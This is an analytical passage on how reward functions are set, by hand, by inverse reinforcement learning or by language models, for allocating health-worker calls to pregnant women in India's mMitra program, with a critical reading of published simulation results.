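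The theorem gives conditions under which this must happen. Let $U(s)$ be the person's utility in state $s$, and let $C(s) \le 0$ describe the states that resources allow. The main condition is that, for every level of utility $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. It holds, for example, in many cases where each feature matters less and less as there is more of it. The theorem also requires that at least one omitted feature can fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any incomplete objective to the limit eventually leaves the person with utility no higher than $u$, however low $u$ is.

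These assumptions fit mMitra poorly. The homogeneous binary reward wrongly gives every woman's listening equal weight, but it doesn't omit high-risk women in the theorem's sense. There is also a limit to how badly a woman can do, since she keeps receiving the recorded messages. The algorithm controls only a fixed number of calls, so at worst it gives all of them to the wrong women. The theorem applies somewhat better to things the reward does leave out, such as how much of a message a woman hears, but the algorithm has little power to reduce these either.

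The school target is a closer fit, because progress far below the passing score doesn't count toward the target, and teaching time spent on pupils near the passing score is taken from other pupils. But a school has limited power to make its weakest pupils worse off, so the result is a warning about the direction of the effect and does not predict its size.

A designer can include everything that matters in a proxy and still choose a harmful objective. In the example by Marklund and colleagues, the proxy gives the final goal its full, large reward, but the agent never moves on from an intermediate step.

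Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to have the system hold every omitted feature constant, so that any improvement in a suitably chosen proxy is a real improvement. This is hard to do when the designers don't know everything they have omitted. The second is to let the person stop the system or replace its objective at regular intervals, each time including the features that currently matter most. They prove that this also leads to improvement, as long as the system doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the person can respond. ARMMAN could do something similar by reviewing who received calls and adjusting the value weights, but it would first need a way to choose those weights.

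## Can the reward be corrected by hand or learned from experts?

The simplest correction is to change the reward values by hand. Jain and colleagues tried this in a simulation of the 2,127 eligible women in their Mumbai records, 597 of them at high risk. Each low-risk woman counted for 0.3 whether or not she was listening, while a high-risk woman still counted for 1 when she listened and 0 when she did not. Under this reward, 388 of the 597 high-risk women, about two-thirds, received no calls.

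### Why the hand-set reward failed

With a reward of 0.3, the planner now receives the same amount for a low-risk woman whether or not she listens, so her value weight and index are both zero. This effect is much stronger than counting her about a third as much as a high-risk woman, which is the judgment that 0.3 appears to express.

High-risk women therefore come first whenever the model predicts that a call would help them. But they all have a weight of 1, so the policy still ignores differences in risk among them and ranks them by uplift, as the default policy does. It calls a woman with an uplift of 0.30 before a woman with an uplift of 0.05, and a risk score of 3 gives no advantage over a score of 2.

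In the simulation, the planner had 71 calls a week for ten weeks. Those 710 calls were enough to reach all 597 women, but only 209 of them got any. If all the calls went to those 209, they averaged 3.4 each. Some calls may have gone to low-risk women instead, because a high-risk woman has a negative index if the model predicts that a call would discourage her, and she then ranks below every woman whose index is zero.

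This result depends on allowing repeat calls. Under the deployed program's later limit of one call per woman, even a policy using the hand-set reward would move down the list and reach nearly all the high-risk women in nine weeks. But the real program has far more women for each available call. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts enrollment at 200,000 women at any one time, with 1,000 calls a week. If 28 percent of those women were at high risk, as in the Mumbai records, calling each of them once would take more than a year. Many would leave the program before their turn, so the order of calls within the high-risk group would matter again.

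The experiment is also a weak test of hand-set rewards in general. Giving low-risk women 0 when they don't listen and 0.3 when they do would have given them a real value weight of 0.3. A low-risk woman with an uplift of 0.30 would then rank equally with an otherwise similar high-risk woman with an uplift of 0.09, and some low-risk women would still get calls.

However, no shared weight would spread the calls more evenly among high-risk women, because it multiplies all their indices by the same number. The planner's objective adds up each woman's rewards, so it does not include the goal of giving every high-risk woman at least one call. To include that goal, the model would need to record who has already had a call, as SAHELI's sleeping states do.

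It is also not obvious that every high-risk woman should get a call. If a call would not change whether a woman listens, it does little except reduce the number of women who have never been called.

### Inferring a reward from behavior

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a way to find a reward that would produce a desired behavior, whereas planners normally start with a reward and work out what to do. Researchers have used it to study what animals are trying to achieve, and engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to score.

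Suppose an experienced health worker has one call left and gives it to a high-risk mother with an uplift of 0.20 instead of a low-risk mother with an uplift of 0.30. If the mothers' listening habits are equally persistent and the health worker is trying to do the most good, we can infer, without asking her for a number, that she thinks a week of listening is worth at least 1.5 times as much for the high-risk mother.

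The inference needs an assumption about how people's choices relate to their goals. Skalse and Abate (2024) call this assumption a behavioral model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Most methods assume that the expert chooses well but makes occasional random errors. If the health worker usually favors the high-risk mother but sometimes doesn't, such a method estimates that she values the two calls nearly equally.

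mMitra presents two further difficulties. No expert has chosen calls by hand for thousands of women, week after week, so there is little behavior to learn from. And a method that treats the whole group as a single decision problem faces $2^{2127}$ possible conditions. Jain and colleagues, the first to apply inverse reinforcement learning to restless bandits, designed an algorithm called WHIRL to deal with both. They found it faster and more accurate than the existing methods they compared it with.

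### How WHIRL works

An expert gives a directive about groups, such as "move calls from risk groups 0 and 1 to 2 and 3", and does not have to judge individual women. The method then converts past records into example allocations that follow the directive. It reassigns calls from women with scores of 0 or 1 to women with scores of 2 or 3 and keeps the weekly budget the same.

WHIRL next searches for the rewards under which these example allocations would be most likely. If $s_t$ is the list of all the women's states in week $t$, $a_t$ is the example's list of calls, and $\pi_R$ is the policy that follows from the rewards $R$, the objective is

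$$\max_R \; \sum_t \log \pi_R(a_t \mid s_t)$$

This requires a policy that assigns probabilities, so WHIRL replaces the strict top-$K$ list with the soft list that Wang and colleagues had developed to train predictions. The algorithm can then work out which way to adjust each reward by multiplying three rates of change:

$$\frac{dL}{dR} = \frac{dL}{d\pi}\cdot\frac{d\pi}{dW}\cdot\frac{dW}{dR}$$

Here $L$ is the objective above. From right to left, the factors measure how the indices change with the rewards, how the probability of a call changes with the indices, and how the fit to the examples changes with that probability.

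The rightmost factor comes from the linear equations that Wang and colleagues wrote for the Whittle index. They used the equations to find how an index changes with the transition probabilities, whereas WHIRL holds those probabilities fixed and finds how the index changes with the reward. Each woman's equations can be solved separately, so a two-state model needs only a 3-by-3 matrix for each index, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of women instead of doubling with each one.

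The two mothers from the earlier worked example can show one step of the search. With weights of 1, the low-risk mother has an index of 0.49 and the high-risk mother 0.33. Suppose there is one call, the soft rule gives it to the high-risk mother with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(W_H-W_L)/0.1}}$$

and the example allocation gives it to her. Her probability starts at 16 percent. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises her weight to 1.27 and lowers the low-risk mother's to 0.59. Her probability is now 78 percent. Further steps would move it closer to 100.

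Finally, the expert sees a simulated preview of the calls the learned reward would produce, and either approves it or changes the directive. This is better than asking for reward numbers, because a health worker can say whether a call list looks right but would struggle to judge whether a weight should be 1.27 or 2. A preview would also have exposed the fault in the hand-set reward before anyone used it.

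### What the simulations found

Jain and colleagues tested WHIRL on the same 2,127 women in 60 simulations, each lasting ten weeks with 71 calls a week. WHIRL left seven high-risk women without a call, compared with 388 under the hand-set reward. They report that the directive to favor high-risk women increased calls to that group by 18 percent and overall listening by 0.3 percent.

The gain in listening is better read as a sign that moving the calls did no visible harm than as a benefit of the new reward. The default policy already tries to maximize listening, so in a simulation with the same transition probabilities, a policy with another aim should do better only by luck or because the Whittle index is an approximation.

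Even that is weak evidence of how much listening each moved call loses, because total listening hardly depends on which women get 71 calls. If high-risk women had been getting calls in proportion to their numbers, an 18 percent increase would mean about four more calls a week. Moving four calls from women with an uplift of 0.30 to women with an uplift of 0.20 would make those calls a third less effective, but it would lose only 0.4 of a listener the following week, out of 2,127 women.

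The count of seven is also hard to reconcile with the 18 percent increase. If a single ten-week run missed only seven high-risk women, at least 590 of its 710 calls went to that group. For this to be an 18 percent increase, the default policy must already have been giving them about 500 calls, or 70 percent, although they were only 28 percent of the women, which is the opposite of the complaint that prompted the work. Perhaps the two figures come from different versions of the test, or a woman counts as never called only if she got no call in any of the 60 runs, which would make the count of seven much less impressive.

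### Rewarding what a woman has heard

Learning a reward could be more useful when the goal depends on more than the woman's characteristics. Jain and colleagues give the example of distinct content, which the reward can account for in their eight-state model of the last three weeks.

Suppose each piece of advice goes out three weeks in a row, so that a woman needs to hear only one of the three messages. A suitable reward would be 1 in every state except 000, where she has missed all three. To see how this reward affects priorities, suppose also that every woman has a 20 percent chance of listening in a week when nobody calls her, regardless of her history, and that we can ignore discounting and later calls. The table gives the number of future points the planner gains if a woman listens next week.

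| Last three weeks, most recent last | Points gained under the deployed reward | Points gained under the new reward |
|---|---|---|
| 000 or 100 | 1 | 2.44 |
| 010 or 110 | 1 | 1.44 |
| Any state ending in 1 | 1 | 0.64 |

If a woman in state 000 listens next week, she earns a point she would otherwise miss that week. Listening next week also adds 0.8 points on average the week after, since she might have listened then anyway, and 0.64 in the third week for the same reason. A woman in state 110 is covered next week whether or not she listens, so listening doesn't add a point that week. If the uplift is the same for both, the woman in state 000 has about 1.7 times the priority.

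No value weight could produce this pattern, but a programmer could write this reward by hand in one line. WHIRL would have an advantage for goals that an expert can describe through examples but can't easily turn into a rule.

### Many rewards explain the same examples

Skalse and Abate stress that observed behavior usually fits many different rewards. Some of this ambiguity is harmless in mMitra, because adding the same bonus to both states or scaling both rewards by the same factor doesn't change a strict list.

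The size of the weight is a more serious problem. The table compares a low-risk woman whose uplift is 0.30 with high-risk women whose habits are equally persistent.

| High-risk woman's uplift | Weight above which she is called first |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 6 |

If the example allocations include only high-risk women with an uplift of 0.20, weights of 2 and 10 fit them equally well under a strict list. The two weights lead to different choices once a woman with an uplift of 0.05 enrolls. With a soft list, the fit keeps improving as the weight grows, because a larger gap makes the example call closer to certain. If every example favors the high-risk woman, no finite weight is best, and the learned weight depends on when training stops.

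How much this ambiguity matters depends on what ARMMAN wants the reward for. Skalse and Abate point out that when the aim is only to copy behavior, the inferred reward doesn't have to match the expert's real goals. So if ARMMAN used WHIRL to make a call list for one group of women, the ambiguity might do no harm. It matters when the same reward has to rank new enrollees, or the same women under a different budget. Skalse and Abate also review earlier research, which found that combining information from several environments can narrow the range of possible rewards. For mMitra, this might mean giving the expert examples from several months and call budgets.

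Another problem is that a method like WHIRL assumes its examples came from someone trying to maximize a reward, but here an editing procedure produced them. If the procedure gives the moved calls to high-risk women without regard to uplift, women who respond poorly get as many example calls as women who respond well. An index policy can match this only by giving the poor responders higher rewards. A woman with an uplift of 0.10 would need three times the weight of a woman with an uplift of 0.30. The learned reward for listening would then be highest for the women who respond least, though no expert had said that their listening matters most.

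Such a reward would also depend on the prediction model in use when WHIRL learned it. If the true uplift of the woman with the weight of 3 is 0.30 and a better model corrects the estimate, her index triples and she moves ahead of women with the same need and response. SAHELI's developers have replaced their prediction model, and ARMMAN would have to relearn the rewards after each replacement.

### Chance as a rival explanation

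The soft list may explain part of the fall from 388 to seven. A strict policy calls the same women as long as their states and indices stay the same. A soft policy sometimes calls women below the cut-off, so it reaches more women even if the rewards are no better.

Jain and colleagues describe a soft list with a softness setting of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but they say only that they ran "the RMAB policy" in the simulations. The results do not show whether that policy was soft or strict.

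The difference could be large. In one common form of soft list, a woman's chance of a call in a given week is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(W-\theta)/\varepsilon}}$$

where $W$ is her index and $\theta$ is the cut-off. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a woman whose index is 0.16 below the cut-off, the gap between the two mothers, will practically never get a call. But a woman only 0.02 below it has a 12 percent chance each week and a 72 percent chance of at least one call in ten weeks. For a woman 0.05 below it, the chance is 6.5 percent in ten weeks. If the researchers counted women who got no call in any of the 60 runs, her chance of escaping the count would be 98 percent.

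The size of the rewards also matters under a soft policy. Dividing everyone's rewards by ten leaves a strict list unchanged, but it shrinks the gaps between the indices, which brings a soft list with the same $\varepsilon$ much closer to a lottery. WHIRL could therefore match widely spread examples partly by making all the rewards small. In that case, the seven would reflect a more random policy rather than a better account of whose listening matters.

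A fair comparison would test the hand-set and learned rewards under the same strict policy, then under the same soft policy. If the number of women never called fell to a similar level with both rewards under the soft policy, randomness would be the more likely explanation.

### What the directive cannot supply

Even if WHIRL's weights match a directive, the directive may be wrong, since the available trials have not shown that high-risk women gain more from listening. WHIRL fits the weights to the directive, so it adds no information about anyone's health. Calling the result a learned reward could lead people to trust it more than they should.

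A directive also doesn't specify how strong the preference is. "Move calls from risk groups 0 and 1 to 2 and 3" could mean moving one call in ten or all of them, and the weights inferred from the examples will be very different in each case. Whoever decides how many calls to move is therefore already making much of the value judgment.

The preview lets the expert catch some mistakes, but it relies on the same estimated transition probabilities as the call list. If the model overestimates how well high-risk women respond to a call, the preview will overstate the number of listeners. Those estimates were poor in the early field tests, so an expert would have been approving a rather unreliable forecast. A preview that breaks the calls down by risk score may also hide a change in some other trait, such as stage of pregnancy.

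The Whittle index may be unsuitable for a program that permits only one call per woman, because it measures the value of calling now on the assumption that further calls are possible. With a single call per woman, a planner also has to consider whether it would be better to wait. Xiong and colleagues simulated 200 patients with sleep apnea, each of whom could get one intervention in ten rounds, and the Whittle policy achieved 46 percent of the best possible result. They generated the transition probabilities at random, so the figure does not carry over to mMitra. Their own method adds a duplicate set of states that a person enters after an intervention and never leaves, which allows the index to account for the limit. A version of WHIRL for today's mMitra would probably need something similar.

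### Reserving calls for high-risk women

ARMMAN could also leave the reward unchanged and reserve part of the weekly budget for women with scores of 2 or 3. Of 71 calls, 40 might go to these women and 31 to everyone else. The ordinary index would rank each group separately. This approach follows the directive without example allocations or training, and staff can check that it worked by counting the calls to each group.

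*Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) suggests a similar rule, objecting that a substantial number of people are never selected under the leading algorithms. Its method mainly guarantees service to individuals, but the paper notes that it could extend to groups by having the planner serve a group's highest-index member whenever the group falls short of its minimum.

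Reserving calls for high-risk women implicitly gives them a value weight. Suppose that in one week the last high-risk woman to get a reserved call has an index of 0.25 and the last low-risk woman called has an index of 0.40. A value weight of about 1.6 for high-risk women would have produced the same list, since $1.6 \times 0.25 = 0.40$. ARMMAN could calculate this weight every week and check whether it seems reasonable.

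The two methods behave differently as conditions change. Suppose that by the following month the most responsive high-risk women have already had their calls, and the last reserved call goes to a woman with an index of 0.10. The implied weight has risen to 4, meaning that the program gives up four times as much predicted listening as it gains from that call. A fixed weight would keep that ratio at 1.6 and let the number of calls to high-risk women fall. A program should prefer a weight if it is confident about how much each woman's listening is worth, and reserved calls if it is confident only that high-risk women should get a decent share of the calls.

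Reserving calls does not by itself prevent the failure of the hand-set reward. If the index decides who gets the reserved calls and repeat calls are allowed, the same responsive women can get them repeatedly. The easiest remedy is to give every high-risk woman one call before anyone gets a second. With 71 calls a week, that would reach all 597 women by the ninth week, provided they stayed eligible.

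*Planning to Fairly Allocate* (2021) offers another option, a lottery that guarantees each person a minimum chance of being served in every period and draws names at random without ever exceeding the budget. If the lottery covered only the 597 high-risk women, that minimum could be at most 71 in 597, or about 12 percent a week. Because each week's draw is independent, about 168 of the women would still have had no call after ten weeks at that rate. But unlike a strict rotation by index, a lottery produces unbiased evidence about how women with low predicted uplift respond to a call.

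If the directive only concerns risk scores, reserving calls and limiting repeats would do most of what WHIRL does, with fewer ways to fail. WHIRL is easier to justify when an expert wants to combine several preferences, when the groups overlap, or when priority should depend on what a woman has recently heard, because a separate quota for each combination would soon become unmanageable. The most useful test would give both methods the same number of calls to high-risk women and compare how many women each reached and how many listened.

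### Use in the field

WHIRL does not appear to have been used in the field. Jain and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that more work was needed before deployment, and nobody seems to have published a field test since. The 2026 chapter by Verma and colleagues does not mention WHIRL, although Aparna Taneja and Milind Tambe worked on both. One of the later directions it lists is using language models to help users steer restless bandit policies. Verma, Nguyen and colleagues took this approach in *PRIORITY2REWARD* to include health workers' preferences, and they too demonstrated their tool only in simulation.

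## Can a language model write a better reward?

Health workers may know which women they most want to reach but not how to write that priority as a reward. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use a language model for this. With the Decision-Language Model, a planner states a priority in ordinary words and the language model writes the reward as a line of code. WHIRL also starts from a stated priority, but it needs example allocations to learn from.

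### From a request to a reward

The language model, Google's Gemini Pro, gets the planner's request, instructions for writing the code, and a list of 36 yes-or-no facts about each woman, such as her age band and income bracket. It writes two candidate rewards. A simulator trains a calling policy on each one and reports what share of all the listening came from each age, education and income group. Gemini picks the candidate whose results fit the request better, and that candidate becomes the starting point for another round.

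One of the requests was to "slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution" while still prioritizing everyone. In one example, one candidate drew 28 percent of the listening from the oldest group and the other drew 32 percent. Gemini picked the one with 32 percent, but it could not have determined from the simulator's report whether that was a slight focus or too strong a one.

To grade the results, Behari and colleagues wrote their own reward for each request, which Gemini did not see. For the oldest women it was

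$$R(s) = 0.1s + 2s \times (\text{oldest age group})$$

The term in brackets is 1 for a woman in the oldest age band and 0 for anyone else. The first part gives every listener 0.1 points, and the second adds 2 points for those in the oldest age band.

The value weights are therefore 2.1 for the oldest women and 0.1 for the rest, a ratio of 21 to 1. A woman in the oldest group with an uplift of 0.02 would come before an otherwise similar younger woman with an uplift of 0.30. That preference is too strong to fit the word "slightly". In another printed example, Gemini's revised reward for the same request was $s + 0.2s \times (\text{oldest age group})$, a ratio of 1.2 to 1, which seems closer to what the words mean.

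### What 0.57 and 0.93 measure

Behari and colleagues tested 16 requests in simulation, using records of 7,668 women from mMitra. They ran each request 200 times with samples of 48 women, and scored every policy by the reward they had written themselves:

$$\text{score} = \frac{R_{\text{policy}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{intended}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Random calls score 0, and a policy trained on the intended reward scores 1. On average, the default policy scored 0.57, Gemini's first drafts scored 0.87 and its revised rewards scored 0.93. (The table in the paper's appendix gives 0.92.)

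When the planner wanted to favor a particular group, the default policy, which uses the homogeneous binary reward, scored 0.57, meaning it achieved only 57 percent of the possible improvement over random calls. Its scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.72 depending on the group. But all 16 intended rewards used the same weights, 2.1 and 0.1, so these losses apply to a planner with very strong priorities. A planner who valued all women equally would lose nothing, and one with a weight of 1.5 or 2 would usually lose less than these figures suggest.

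The 0.93 probably overstates Gemini's ability. The sample prompt in the appendix includes a worked example for a request to favor women who are both older and richer. The example's answer uses the same 0.1 and 2 as the hidden rewards, so a model that copied those numbers only had to find the right groups.

Three of the requests match the three parts of ARMMAN's risk score, although none of the 16 combined them.

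| Women to favor | Default policy | First draft | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest income bracket | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Low education | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Do not own their phone | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

Low education may have got the lowest revised score of all 16 requests because the researchers counted only illiterate women as having low education. Gemini's rewards nearly always included illiterate women, but more than half of the facts they used were ones the researchers had left out. If Gemini was adding women who had left school after a few years, many health workers would agree with that choice.

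The opposite happened with phone ownership. Gemini's rewards seldom used the facts that the researchers had chosen, "husband owns the phone" and "family owns the phone", yet they scored 0.97. Gemini probably wrote "not the woman's own phone" instead, which picks out the same women.

### When the request is ambiguous

In the vaguest request, the researchers asked Gemini to "infer technical challenges in reaching the phone" that might put a woman at risk, and to give such women a slight preference. They had in mind women who use a husband's or relative's phone. In the printed example, Gemini's first draft favored women who were illiterate, used their husband's phone or preferred evening calls. Its revision favored women who used their husband's phone and were linked to an NGO, ARMMAN or a primary health center. If those three links cover everyone in the program, the extra condition has no effect,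 and the reward leaves out women who use another relative's phone.

Even so, the average score on this request rose from 0.79 to 0.92 with revision. Behari and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have found substitute traits that correlate with the intended ones. Such a reward can work well on one set of records and fail in another region where the traits no longer correlate, and a planner who saw only the score would not know about this risk.

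The researchers recommend that health experts watch the simulated results and step in when the model misreads a request. They also note that they tested only English, while mMitra's women and health workers mostly speak Indian languages. Newer language models would probably misread fewer requests than Gemini Pro did. But if a planner writes "slightly" without having chosen a number, no model can work out the number from that word.

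A planner who already knows what weight to use hardly needs a language model, because a form with a list of groups and a box for the weight would produce the same line of code. The language model is more useful when a request combines several traits, or when the planner doesn't know how the records describe those traits.

### Choosing between two favored groups

Requests often name more than one group. If a planner asks to prioritize both low-income women and older women, a reward can satisfy only one half of the request. Verma and colleagues found in *Balancing Act* that this often happened with the Decision-Language Model. In their fully synthetic data, it left the worse-served of the two favored groups listening 7.8 percent less, on average, than under the default policy.

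Their alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, takes the final decision away from the language model. Gemini writes 20 candidate rewards. A separate program simulates each one and scores it on each part of the request, and a welfare rule that the user has picked combines the scores and selects a winner. Suppose three candidates raise listening in the two groups by these percentages:

| Candidate | Low-income women | Older women | Sum | Product | Minimum |
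|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | **14** | 24 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 13 | **40** | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 | **6** |

The *utilitarian* rule picks the largest sum, candidate A. The *Nash* rule picks the largest product, candidate B, because a product suffers when one of its factors is small. The *egalitarian* rule looks only at the group that gains least and picks candidate C. All three come from one formula, the generalized mean of the scores $s_1, \dots, s_\ell$:

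$$f_p = \left(\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the utilitarian rule, letting $p$ approach 0 gives the Nash rule, and letting $p$ approach minus infinity gives the egalitarian rule.

The formula requires positive scores, but a group's score is negative when its listening falls. This matters most for the Nash rule, because two negative scores have a positive product. The program could avoid negative scores by measuring listening as a percentage of its level under the default policy, so that candidate A scores 112 and 102. But then A has the largest product, and the Nash rule picks it instead of B. A user who chooses the Nash rule as a compromise therefore also has to check how the program measures the scores.

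Verma and colleagues prove that moderate errors in the scores do limited damage. If every score is between 90 percent of its true value and the true value divided by 0.9, the chosen reward's result is at most 19 percent below the best result from any of the 20 candidates, which are the only rewards the rule can pick. The planner still adds up points under whichever reward the rule picks, so this method differs from building a welfare rule into the planner's own objective.

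### Side effects on other groups

The number of calls is fixed, so giving more to one group leaves fewer for others, and the planner may not notice who loses them. When Verma and colleagues had the Decision-Language Model write a reward for "Prioritize agents with low income", listening rose among low-income women and fell among highly educated women, whom the request had not mentioned. They call this an *unintended utility shift*.

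The Social Choice Language Model lets the user add a clause against such shifts. For each trait the request leaves out, the program compares the distribution of listening under the candidate reward with the distribution under the default policy. It measures the difference with the *earth mover's distance*, which grows with how much listening moves between groups and how far it moves. A candidate reward that causes large shifts scores low on that clause.

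The table gives the average results for 18 requests, each favoring one or two groups. The gain is the percentage change in the favored group's listening compared with the default policy, or the sum of the two changes when a request favors two groups.

| Method | Clause against shifts | Gain for favored groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | No | 6.8 | 0.302 |
| Decision-Language Model | Yes | −0.3 | 0.276 |
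| Social Choice Language Model | No | 13.1 | 0.316 |
| Social Choice Language Model | Yes | 15.4 | 0.099 |

In the Social Choice Language Model, the clause cut unintended shifts by more than two-thirds. Putting the same request in the Decision-Language Model's prompt barely reduced the shifts and eliminated the gain. This supports scoring each goal separately instead of asking a language model to weigh them all at once.

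The rise from 13.1 to 15.4 is less convincing. An extra goal should not help the planner reach the original one, because the program could have picked the same reward without it. The two figures have standard errors of about 0.9, so chance could explain the difference. The safer conclusion is that adding the clause did not noticeably hurt performance on the original goal.

These results also depend on how the researchers simulated the calls. The women's traits and their listening without calls came from ARMMAN's records, but few women had received calls, so the researchers generated the calls' effects. In all three datasets, they made calls work better for women with lower incomes and for women with more education, though nobody knows whether real calls do. In the simulations, favoring low-income women therefore gave up little of the calls' total benefit. Highly educated women had more to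 lose, since the default policy would have given many of them priority.

A clause against shifts can protect only the traits that someone lists, and these experiments used only age, income and education. The clause can also block part of what ARMMAN asks for. Favoring women with high risk scores means moving calls toward women with little schooling, which conflicts with holding the distribution by education steady.

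### Adding a bonus to the default reward

The Decision-Language Model replaces the default reward completely, so nothing stops total listening from collapsing. *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) keeps the default reward and has the language model add a small bonus or penalty for calling women in certain groups. In the paper's five-round comparison, total listening under the Decision-Language Model swung widely and at one point dropped sharply, while under VORTEX it stayed high after a small initial fall.

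The planner collects the bonus for making the call, whether or not the woman listens afterwards. In the Bellman equations, a bonus of $b$ for calling cancels a subsidy of $b$ for not calling, so the bonus raises a woman's Whittle index from $W$ to $W + b$, whereas a value weight multiplies the index. The two mothers in the earlier worked example have indices of 0.49 and 0.33, so any bonus above 0.16 for the high-risk mother would reverse their order.

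The difference between a value weight and a bonus matters most for women who would not respond to a call. No weight can lift such a woman's index above zero, but a bonus of 0.20 raises it to 0.20. She would then rank ahead of a low-risk woman whose listening a call would improve slightly. A bonus suits a program that wants to reach certain women even if the call doesn't change their listening, while a weight suits one that values what the call achieves.

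Xiong and Tambe simulated 800 mothers, half with low and half with high incomes. The default policy gave 78 percent of the calls to high-income mothers. After a request to favor low incomes, low-income mothers got 75 percent. Because the population was simulated, the 78 percent shows that the default policy can strongly favor richer women but doesn't measure how much it favors them in mMitra. Every preference they tested reduced total reward, as expected when the default policy is already close to the maximum, but the loss can be small. In one printed run, older mothers' share of the calls rose from 47.6 to 53.3 percent and the total reward fell by 0.7 percent.

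The same run casts doubt on the method's mathematical guarantee. Xiong and Tambe prove that the process settles on a reward where neither total listening nor the fit to the request can improve without hurting the other. The proof assumes that the written feedback to the language model points in roughly the right direction on average. But in this run, the program reported that older mothers' share was above the 50 percent target and then recommended a larger bonus "to reach 50% coverage", and the language model returned the same numbers as before.

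Another way to protect the original goal is to leave the reward unchanged. In *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026) worked with the country's health ministry to choose which rural health posts to upgrade. They argue that turning nuanced advice into a numerical reward is a bottleneck, and that the resulting reward can distort the original aim. In their system, the language model reads the experts' advice and changes how many upgrades each district gets, moving at most two at a time. A standard algorithm then picks the sites and guarantees a minimum level of population coverage.

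The guaranteed coverage is a fraction $1 - e^{-\alpha\beta}$ of the best possible coverage, where the planner sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the share of sites that must be nearly as good as the best remaining site, and $\beta$ is how close to it they must be. Even with both at 1, the guarantee is 63 percent, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.8$ it falls to 33 percent, though actual results can be much better. For mMitra, a similar system could set the number of calls reserved for each group.

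### Training a model to write rewards

The methods described so far use a general-purpose language model and run many simulations for each request. A nonprofit might prefer a small model that runs on its own computers, keeps its data private and writes a good reward on the first attempt. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model from comparisons between pairs of rewards.

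They started from direct preference optimization, a common training method that makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in each pair. Their version, DPO-PRO, trusts uncertain preferences less. Suppose judges favor one reward with probability $q$ and the model already leans the same way. DPO-PRO replaces $q$ with

$$\hat{p} = \max\left\{0,\; q - \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}\right\}$$

where $\rho$ sets the amount of caution. With $\rho = 0.1$, a 70 percent preference counts as about 56 percent, while a unanimous preference stays at 100 percent. This discourages the model from becoming confident where the judges were divided.

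The judge was GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, not a health worker. For each of 190 requests, it wrote 20 rewards and compared 50 pairs of them by looking at the simulated results of each, for a total of 9,500 comparisons. To imitate unreliable judges, the researchers then mixed 30 percent of the opposite preference into each comparison. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's reward to a reference reward from the data.

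| Training method | Original preferences | With added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| DPO-PRO | 35.3% | 63.9% |

DPO-PRO did worse on the original preferences and better on the noisy ones. Its own result rose from 35.3 to 63.9 percent with the noise, which is odd because noise should not help. One explanation is that this kind of noise weakens preferences without ever reversing them, which may stop the model from learning GPT-4o mini's quirks too well. For example, a 90 percent preference becomes a 66 percent one.

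*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* reports a second test, in which a smaller model was also scored with rewards that Behari and colleagues had written by hand. Adding noise again raised the reward score of every training method. The best version of DPO-PRO scored 5,905, above standard training at 5,707 and slightly below the Decision-Language Model at 6,073. Unlike the Decision-Language Model, the model trained with DPO-PRO needed no simulations to answer a request.

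Win rates were much lower than in the first test, at 17.8 percent for the best version of DPO-PRO and 24.8 percent for the Decision-Language Model. GPT-4o mini judged both the training pairs and the results, so these figures measure how well each method matches its judgments and don't show what a health worker would prefer.

In one printed example, the request was to prefer young and elderly women, but the rewards the models wrote also depended on factors other than age. The model with standard training gave every listener 1 point, plus 3 for the favored age groups, 2 for little schooling and 1 for low income. A middle-aged woman who listened and had little schooling and a low income therefore counted for 4 points, as much as an elderly listener with neither disadvantage. The DPO-PRO model left out income but kept schooling.

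### Who writes the request, and who can contest it?

No field test of these tools seems to have been published. The trials in the 2026 chapter by Verma and colleagues all used the homogeneous binary reward, so no woman in mMitra is known to have gained or lost a call because of a reward written by a language model.

If ARMMAN did use one, the person typing the request would have considerable power. Behari and colleagues worked with ARMMAN to make sure their 16 requests reflected health experts' goals, but they do not describe asking the mothers. Four of the requests favored women who had registered through an NGO and preferred calls at a certain time of day. The system wrote rewards for these about as successfully as for the requests about poverty. It has no step for checking whether a priority is justified, so an office could request more calls for its own clients. *A Component-Based Survey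 of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists "misaligned or strategic human feedback" among the problems for future research.

The choice of data also limits what health workers can ask for. Behari and colleagues left out pregnancy history, partly to focus on broader social traits, so health workers could not use their system to favor women who had miscarried. Leaving it out protects sensitive information but removes some of the most direct evidence of medical risk.

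A woman who loses priority has little chance to object, because she doesn't know a ranking exists. She can still refuse a call or request one. Behari and colleagues add that they intend their system only for extra calls, beyond the ordinary service, to help underrepresented groups. Then nobody would lose a call she would otherwise have had. But in their simulations the system divided a single fixed budget, and a nonprofit with too few health workers would be tempted to use it the same way.

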